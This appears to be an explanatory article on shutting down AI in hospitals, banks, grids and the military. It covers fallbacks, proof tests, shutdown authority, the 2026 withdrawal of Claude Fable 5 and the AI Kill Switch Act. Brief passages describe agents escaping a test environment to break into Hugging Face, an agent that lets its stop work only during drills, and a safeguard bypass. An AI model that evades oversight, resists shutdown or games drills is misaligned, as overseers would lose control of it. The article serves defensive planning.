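The harm from stopping an AI depends on what it was doing, and essential services use AI very differently. In 2024, 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic patient records, up from 66 percent a year earlier, according to the federal office for health information technology. Most of them used it to estimate how a patient's condition would develop. The share has probably risen in the two years since, but it doesn't measure how much hospitals depend on the AI. Doctors and nurses can still examine patients without the predictions.

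Payment companies depend on AI much more heavily. Mastercard reported in 2024 that its AI helped banks score 143 billion transactions a year for signs of fraud, or about 16 million an hour. If one person could check 20 an hour, replacing the AI would take more than 800,000 people on duty at all times. The only realistic fallback is simpler software, such as a rule that approves small purchases and blocks unusual ones.

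Power grids seem to depend on AI less. Grid operators use it mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, while conventional software and human operators balance the supply. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to read reports about equipment outages. In transport, most trains and airliners use conventional automation. Driverless taxis, however, cannot move without their AI, and some have blocked traffic when they stopped.

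Each service needs its own safe state. The table gives plausible examples.

| Service | Task of the AI | Safe state after a stop | Minimum service without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Warns that a patient may get worse | Staff know the warnings are off and check patients on a schedule | Triage and urgent care |
| Power grid | Forecasts demand and solar output | The power stays on, with extra reserve to cover forecasting errors | Supply for everyone at a higher cost, or for priority users |
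| Payments | Scores transactions for fraud | Large and unusual payments wait | Everyday purchases up to a limit |
| Driverless taxis | Drives the car | The car is out of traffic and passengers can get out | Other transport, and staff who can move the cars |

In the hospital, the danger is that nobody notices the AI has stopped working. A nurse who relies on its warnings may take silence to mean that every patient is well. Victorian railways had a rule for a similar problem. A driver whose train set off a small explosive warning on the track had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as danger. A hospital can treat silence the same way if the software regularly signals that it is working and an alarm sounds when a signal is missed.

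Railways also show that a system may need to keep running for a while to reach a safe state. On current trains in London, a passenger alarm does not apply the brakes between stations, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers need to know this. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw little response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A plan for stopping an AI should therefore include a message to the people who depend on it.

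### Seven months to replace Claude at the Pentagon

A service copes best with losing its AI if it can choose the date. The U.S. Department of Defense could do this in 2026, when it decided to remove Claude, then the only AI model on its classified systems. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes Claude's main task as sifting through intelligence reports, summarizing them and finding patterns. Much of this work ran through Maven, Palantir's data platform.

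The dispute concerned Anthropic's refusal to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes", and when talks failed it declared the company a supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline moved:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
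|---|---|---|
| February 27 | The defense secretary announces the ban and allows six months | August 27 |
| March 6 | A first memo allows 180 days | September 2 |
| April 2 | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days | September 29 |

The March memo also allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. By September 10, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's technology, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems, but the published dates suggest a delay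 of less than six weeks.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called installing a different model simple. The Pentagon also had slower work to do: rebuilding the connections to other software, getting security approval for the replacement and retraining people. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that an official said in March it would take more than a month just to begin the switch in the operations against Iran.

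Administrative steps took up much of the time. The Air Force issued its own order seven weeks after the April memo, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice only on July 9, when more than half of the 180 days had passed. The notice gave contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products, though some had heard earlier. Finding every use is difficult because software companies build on each other's services, so a customer may not know that a product relies on Claude.

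The switch seems to have gone well. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said it had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Both men had reasons to call the switch a success, since Palantir runs Maven and Michael had led the talks with Anthropic. Neither remark addresses a subtler risk. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University warned in March that people who have learned to look for Claude's typical mistakes may overlook the different ones its replacement makes.

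This was also a fairly easy case. Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to weapons. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of the BBC story, says the department moved to other models, so it never had to work without AI. Going back to human analysts would have been much harder. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days.

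Michael now thinks relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He is right, and a service that already has a second model connected and approved could skip most of those seven months.

### Losing a system without notice

Anthropic's other customers had far less time in June 2026, when the company withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the government's order. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and full access took 19 days to return. For a customer who used Fable 5 for daily work, the effect was the same as a technical failure. Anthropic argued that other public models were about as capable. If so, customers who could switch quickly would have lost little, while those who had built their software around one model faced a smaller version of the Pentagon's problem.

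A technical failure comes without warning. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Most could not start up to receive a correction over the network, so technicians often had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they could examine.

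Those machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, so counting machines would have greatly underestimated the damage. The software that failed was also a safety product. A monitor or kill switch with deep access to every system could cause the same kind of failure, so companies should send updates to a few machines first.

The outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 shows how a failure can spread through dependencies. Two automated programs that maintained network addresses in northern Virginia interfered with each other and deleted the address of a major database service. Other Amazon services relied on the database, as did apps and websites around the world whose users had never heard of it. The database was unreachable for about three hours, but some of Amazon's services took more than 14 hours to recover fully.

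A company that buys AI from two suppliers can still lose both to a single failure if both suppliers run their models in the same data centers, or if staff log in to both through the same identity service.

### Making a plan

The preparations follow from these cases. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide what to do with suspicious payments. It could prepare as follows:

1. **Map the dependencies.** The bank lists everything that uses the AI's decisions, and everything the AI needs in order to make them. For each connection, it records what happens when no answer arrives.
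2. **Set the longest tolerable outage.** Managers decide how long payments can wait before customers suffer serious harm, such as missing a rent payment.
3. **Define a safe state.** When the AI stops, suspicious payments wait in a queue that the AI cannot change.
4. **Provide a fallback.** Trained staff take over the difficult cases, and simple rules decide the rest.
5. **Keep people in practice.** The staff regularly decide cases without the AI.
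6. **Rehearse.** The bank switches the AI off on purpose and measures how well the fallback works.
7. **Plan the restart.** Staff know what they have to check before the AI gets its work back, and how quickly its share may grow.

The map shows who will notice when an AI is switched off, while the record of where the AI runs lists what an operator must switch off. The map's most useful entry may be what each program does when it gets no answer from the AI. A payment program could block all payments, approve them all or keep using yesterday's risk scores. Engineers may not know which until they disconnect the AI in a test environment.

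An organization has to discover the problem, call in staff and reach full working speed within the longest outage the service can tolerate. If payments can wait two hours but staff need three to get started, the bank has to keep some of them on duty or use automatic rules for the first hours. Managers should also plan for an outage that lasts for weeks, like the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5, because people who agree to work through one night cannot keep doing so for that long.

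#### How many people the fallback needs

Suppose the AI makes 400 decisions an hour, and a trained employee can make 20, or one every three minutes. Replacing the AI completely takes

400 ÷ 20 = 20 employees on duty

If only 8 are available, they can make 8 × 20 = 160 decisions an hour. That is 40 percent of the load, so the bank has to shed the other 240 decisions an hour.

To shed load, the bank can refuse those payments, delay them or decide them by a simple rule, and it should choose in advance. For instance, if 60 percent of the suspicious payments are below $50, it could approve those automatically and give the rest to the staff. Even if all 240 payments were fraudulent, the bank would lose less than $12,000 an hour. Many banks would accept that for a day. A hospital cannot treat its patients this way, so it needs more staff or a way to send patients elsewhere.

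Delaying decisions creates a backlog that can take longer to clear than the outage lasted, though delay is often the most tempting choice because it seems harmless. After a six-hour outage, 1,440 payments would be waiting. If the AI can make 500 decisions an hour when it returns, and 400 new cases keep arriving each hour, it can clear only 100 old ones an hour. The last customers would wait more than 14 hours after the outage ended.

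The sum also has to allow for shifts. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Twenty posts take at least 84, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few companies will keep that many people in reserve for a long outage, so they have good reason to work out how much load they can shed.

*The Law of Stop* similarly proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum level of service during an AI interruption, rather than their normal level. It also recommends keeping copies of essential records offline, where the AI cannot alter them, and testing whether staff can restore them. Without those records, even 20 well-trained employees could not tell which payments had already gone out.

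### Keeping people in practice

The calculation assumes that employees can still make 20 sound decisions an hour after months of leaving the work to the AI. Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies here too, and a study of colonoscopies has since given some evidence for it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, examined four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

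The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had begun using AI for some of their other patients, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

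The drop was large and fast, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had earlier without it, which suggests something else had changed as well. The study is a good reason to measure how people perform without AI, but its figures should not serve as an estimate for other professions.

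At the bank, a modest loss of speed would matter a great deal. If the 8 employees could make only 15 decisions an hour each, they would handle 120 an hour, and the bank would have to shed 70 percent of the load instead of 60. A loss of accuracy would be harder to notice, since the bank may not discover wrong decisions until weeks later.

Regular practice takes little staff time in comparison. If 20 employees each spend four hours a month deciding real cases without the AI, they make 1,600 decisions, roughly 0.6 percent of the about 288,000 the AI makes in the same month. The bank also learns from these sessions how fast and accurate its fallback is. Nobody knows how much practice is enough to preserve a skill in a given job, so the bank should increase the hours if the results get worse.

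Practice works only if employees have a source of knowledge other than the AI. McDermid gives the example of a judge who can consult case law as well as software that recommends prison sentences. If a bank's staff can see only the AI's risk score, they will have no information to base decisions on once the AI is gone.

### Restarting

Turning everything back on at once can cause a second failure. When Amazon's database returned in October 2025, a system that kept track of the company's physical servers tried to reconnect with all of them. There were so many that requests expired before the system could finish them and had to go back in the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Amazon acknowledged in its account of the outage that it had no established procedure for this situation.

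The bank can avoid a similar pileup by returning a small share of cases to the AI first, while the staff continue with the rest. The bank should also enter the decisions people made during the outage, or the AI may treat payments the staff have already approved or refused as pending. If the bank stopped the AI because of its behavior, the staff need evidence that the fault is fixed before they return any work to it. Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, after training a classifier to block the method the government had pointed to for getting around its safeguards.

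Some services recover slowly even if the AI is restored quickly. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop*, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to return to full capacity. That recovery time counts toward the longest outage a city can tolerate, so a city in this position needs stored water more than a faster kill switch.

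### Exit plans in EU financial law

Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. It covers digital services in general, which would normally include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

A firm must have an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to customers. The firm must put the exit plan in writing, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Contracts must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

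DORA also requires several of the other preparations. Firms must document which functions depend on which systems, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, set recovery times and test their continuity plans at least once a year. A bank that follows these rules has largely mapped its dependencies.

These duties would have helped with a removal like the Pentagon's, which allowed months for the move, but they offer less protection against a sudden order. A transition period is a promise by the supplier, and Anthropic could not have kept that promise in June 2026 without defying its government. Firms can also choose another AI supplier as their alternative, so a bank can comply without showing that it could work without AI.

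*The Law of Stop* finds the same gap in American continuity rules, which don't require hospitals, power companies or banks to be able to deliver their services without AI. Its proposal for a guaranteed minimum would fill the gap. The cost of meeting that minimum would be reasonable where people or simple rules did the work until recently, but much higher for a service that never existed without AI. Regulators might have to accept that such a service will stop, and require only that it stops safely.

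### Drills and proof tests

A written plan can fail because people don't think to use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases prove little, and publicity about the death may have had more effect than the campaign.

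The bank could start with a drill in which managers talk through an outage hour by hour. A stronger test is to disconnect the AI during a quiet period, with staff ready to reconnect it. Later drills can take place at busy times and without warning. In each drill, the bank should measure how long people took to notice the outage, how many decisions they made and how many were wrong.

Engineers also have to test the stop mechanism itself, because a broken one looks just like a working one until somebody needs it. In process plants, they call this a proof test. If a mechanism breaks down at random λ times a year on average, and a full test takes place every *T* years, then

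average chance that it fails when needed ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

The chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λ*T*, as long as this is small. A fault can appear at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. For a stop mechanism that breaks down 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
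| One year | 5% |
| Three months | 1.3% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One week | 0.1% |

Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the risk to a twelfth without changing the mechanism. But the formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that someone repairs the faults immediately, and that testing causes no new ones.

The first of these assumptions is especially important. Suppose the bank's monthly test only checks that the stop button sends a signal. This finds 80 percent of faults. The others, such as a program that ignores the signal, come to light only in a full test every five years. The average chance of failure is then

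0.1 × (0.8 × 1/12 + 0.2 × 5) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.3%

This is slightly worse than one full test a year, so a company that tests often but superficially may be less safe than one that switches its AI off completely once a year.

AI systems also change more often than valves do. An update to the model, the software around it or the access rules can break a stop that worked the day before, so engineers should repeat the test after every significant change instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

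The formula does not apply to a system that resists being shut down, because it assumes that faults are accidents, unrelated to when someone needs the stop. Sabotage also breaks this assumption. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for automatic shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. If the attackers had disabled the controllers shortly before causing an emergency, the shutdown would have had a close to 100 percent chance of failing, however recently the plant had passed a test.

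An agent that works against its operators could do the same, or could let the stop work whenever it recognizes a drill. More frequent tests may catch tampering, but they cannot produce a reliable percentage for such an agent. The stop mechanism has to be on separate equipment, with credentials the agent cannot obtain. Engineers can then use the formula for the mechanism's ordinary faults, and test whether an agent could break into it by having people try.

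## Deciding who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

A stop mechanism can pass every test and still fail in an emergency because nobody uses it, or because people disagree about who has the right to. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that designing a kill switch is a legal and institutional problem as well as a technical one. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system:

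- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

For an escalator, all four questions have simple answers. The red button stops the whole machine immediately, anyone may press it, the danger is in plain sight, and recognizing the danger takes no special knowledge. Yet the riders who passed the man trapped near Boston did not press the button, even though two of them saw he needed help and briefly pulled at him. Making a button easy to use also makes misuse easier. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because a prankster could make riders fall by pressing one. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

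Trained people with clear instructions also fail to stop. When an airliner's approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast, the pilot is supposed to break off the landing and go around. Pilots do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, even though they have the controls, the authority, the expertise and a defined trigger. Most of these landings presumably end well, and each safe landing makes the rule seem less important.

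People who supervise an AI agent that is usually right face the same temptation. Somebody must therefore have the duty to decide whether to stop it, not just permission to do so, and the rule should also set what happens if that person does not decide in time. OpenAI's procedure for severe alarms makes a pause the default in that case.

### How often people stop harmful AI

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using his own judgment and rules he had set in advance. He excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

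| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases. This is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because many harms were complete before anyone could react, and a withdrawal after that point does not count as a stop. In 2016, for instance, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one with no stop. The database probably also misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm, because these rarely make the news.

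The table is better evidence about who or what stops a system. In the cases where a system was stopped, a person or an institution stopped it 87 percent of the time, and a built-in cutoff did so 13 percent of the time.

Perez also found that, of the 632 cases where a stop would have been possible but did not exist, 506 lacked a legal authority to require one and 126 lacked the technology. This result depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Both models referred to the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent.

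The pattern is reversed for agents. Of the 35 cases in which an autonomous system could have had a stop but did not, 30 lacked the technology to stop it. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it suggests a law giving someone the power to stop an agent will achieve little unless it also requires a technical means of stopping it. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, though half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few agents were in use.

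### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the technical means of stopping a model worked within hours, while the other three questions had no agreed answer.

Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defense against cyberattacks. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers that blocked requests flagged as risky. American and British government testers had examined its safeguards before the release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and the government received their report.

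On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the call setting the 90-minute deadline came at 1 p.m. and mentioned a "national security threat" without details. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models unless the department granted a license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

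Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the technique uncover a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

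They also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. Every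 other model the company tested could do the same, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Those tests are the most informative evidence in the dispute, but they come from the company that wanted its product back. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published the order or a technical finding that would let outsiders check its case. War on the Rocks attributes the failure to the lack of any trusted process for evaluating such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. Both critics and defenders of the order could accept that explanation.

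The legal basis is uncertain too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the government's authority under export law plausible. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that using a model on a company's server may not count as an export, because the user never receives the software. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute could support the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that developers now effectively need government permission to release an advanced model, although Congress has never passed such a requirement.

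### How much evidence is enough

A stop is worth ordering if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it causes. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping, the condition is

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose an invoice-paying agent may be sending $200,000 to a fraudster. Pausing it for an hour costs $500 in staff time, so a pause makes sense if the probability of fraud is above 0.25 percent. Keeping it off for a week costs $50,000 in late fees and damaged relations with suppliers, so the probability would have to be above 25 percent. A long or broad stop therefore needs much stronger evidence than a short or narrow one. A good fallback lowers the cost of stopping, so an organization that has prepared for an outage can act on weaker evidence.

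Aviation regulators act this way when many lives are at stake. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The American order set no date for the plane's return. In November 2020 the regulator published the corrections that operators had to make to each aircraft before it could fly again.

*H* includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. If an attacker could get the same help from another public model, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little harm, even if the bypass worked as reported. Comparing Fable 5 with other models was therefore the most useful test, and Anthropic had already begun it on the day of the order. A stop of a few days would have been defensible while government testers repeated the comparison, but nothing the government has made public justifies 19 days.

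The people who notice a problem first often lack the authority to act on it. Perez calls this a question of standing, and older industries have found ways to deal with it. Rules from 1898 for London's Metropolitan Railway required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, to carry the small explosives that warned train drivers to stop. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and gave the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

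With AI, the developer usually knows most about a system and also loses most if it stops. Banks and hospitals that use the system see its failures in daily work, but cannot inspect the model. Perez proposes giving them access to the developer's test records and obliging regulators to respond when they present credible evidence of danger. A company can apply the same idea internally by letting many people pause a system and only a few restart it. For the invoice agent, the rule might be:

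| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent for one hour | Anyone who works with its invoices | One payment that looks wrong |
| Keep it stopped and revoke its credentials | The manager on duty | Nobody has explained the payment within the hour |
| Restart it | A manager who does not depend on its output | Staff have found the cause and tested the correction |

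As with any stop button, the first row works only if a mistaken pause brings no penalty.

### What existing laws require

Few AI laws specify who may order a shutdown, or on what evidence. Perez examined forty documents that govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements about stopping AI in seven. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law. Only three provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content.

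The proportion, 7 in 40, is less informative than it seems. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws about companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it 7 in 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and policies that could not have bound anyone. It omits laws about particular activities, some of which grant stronger powers. In 2023, for instance, California's motor vehicle agency suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Anyone responsible for a system therefore has reason to check the rules for its industry as well as the AI laws.

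The main provisions and proposals for stopping a running system differ in who may act and when:

| Law or proposal | Who may stop the system | On what grounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | None specified | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organization using it, which must suspend its own use | Reason to think that it endangers health, safety or rights | Enacted |
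| Korea, Article 60 of the informatization law | The head of any central government agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| UK amendment | A government minister | An AI security or operational emergency | Proposed |
| U.S. AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by order | A "covered incident" that has occurred | Proposed |

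In the EU, the provider has to build in the stop button, and the organization using the system has to assign someone who can press it. An organization that suspends its own use must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, but it cannot decide whether other customers continue using the system. Public authorities may not press the button themselves, but they can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, and may allow up to 15 working days for this. The European Commission can also require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

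As adopted in 2024, the Act required Articles 14 and 26 to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Korea's provision comes closest to a general emergency power. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government may only recommend that companies build in a way to shut their systems down, and the law does not say which of the government's many agencies should act. Perez doubts that the arrangement would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

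The British proposal, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them as a last resort. When A-Team Insight described it in spring 2026, the government had not endorsed it and the House of Commons had not yet considered it. Such amendments rarely pass without government support.

No American AI law gives an official the power to halt a running system. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, including a model's attempts to deceive its developer in order to escape control, but those laws don't let the agencies that receive the reports stop the model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

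### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fill part of this gap. Its text of July 13, 2026 would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

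The Secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
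- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate, so it could suspend one pattern of use instead of the whole system. The company would have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this, for example by inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also challenge it in a federal appeals court.

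A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine for ignoring an order would far exceed what it earned by refusing. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply. The Attorney General could then ask a court to enforce the order.

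The bill is still not law. Ted Lieu introduced it on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, and it went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

#### Would it have covered the events of 2026?

Supporters of the bill cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece on the sponsor's website, calls it a warning shot. But the agents that broke in were taking part in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

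The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so that part of the exclusion would not protect OpenAI once its agents had escaped and were attacking another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the hacking test was still running during the break-in, so a company could argue that everything its agents did was part of the test. The argument is weak, because the exclusion is meant to let developers safely provoke bad behavior in a laboratory, but nobody should have to settle it during an emergency. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

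It is also unclear whether the bill covers models a company uses only internally, because the bill's text describes technology the company makes available to others.

Even if the break-in counted, an order would probably have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruder on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4. It had stopped the last known version of the model six days before that, without being ordered to. A deadline measured in hours would be more useful for ongoing incidents.

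The bill would not have authorized the June order against Anthropic either. Getting around a model's safeguards fits none of the four categories unless it results in death or damage on the required scale, and the finding came from researchers testing the model. These limits protect companies from a shutdown over a minor flaw, but a government worried about misuse would have to rely on export law again.

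### Objections to mandated kill switches

Opponents argue that a kill switch can cause a disaster. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) calls the idea of an AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators science fiction and a poor basis for policy. That scenario is speculative, but the bill also covers less severe failures, and agents had broken out of OpenAI's test environment the same month.

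The danger from attackers is more concrete. The malicious software in the Saudi petrochemical plant targeted the shutdown controllers, and an agent in *Agents of Chaos* shut itself down on an impostor's orders. Each additional person who can order a stop is another person an attacker can impersonate. Perez replies that the system receiving a stop command should verify both who sent it and whether that person may order that particular stop. An organization could also let one person pause a single agent but require two people to order a stop that affects a whole hospital.

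How serious the danger of attack is depends on the shutdown mechanism's design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would order the company to switch off its servers rather than do so directly. The company can already switch them off, so the Act would add few new points of attack. Chips that stop working without a government license would give attackers a much more attractive target.

Political abuse is harder to guard against. CEPA points out that the government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's ban when the government acted against the company in June. The R Street Institute asks whether the government may now shut down an AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability, which every model has. The IAPP is less suspicious and sees the episode as a contested safety measure that reached foreign nationals mainly because export law was the only tool available.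 Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right while the order and the evidence remain secret.

That secrecy is an argument for a shutdown law, provided the law limits the power. Without a specific law, officials will use whatever general power they have, as they did in June. Perez would require each order to include its reasons, what the company must do to resume, and who decides whether it has done so. Perez would also have each order expire after a short period unless the agency shows that it is still necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a report to Congress and court review, but it sets no expiry date and no conditions for resuming. A company could wait a week for the Secretary's answer and much longer for a judge's ruling.

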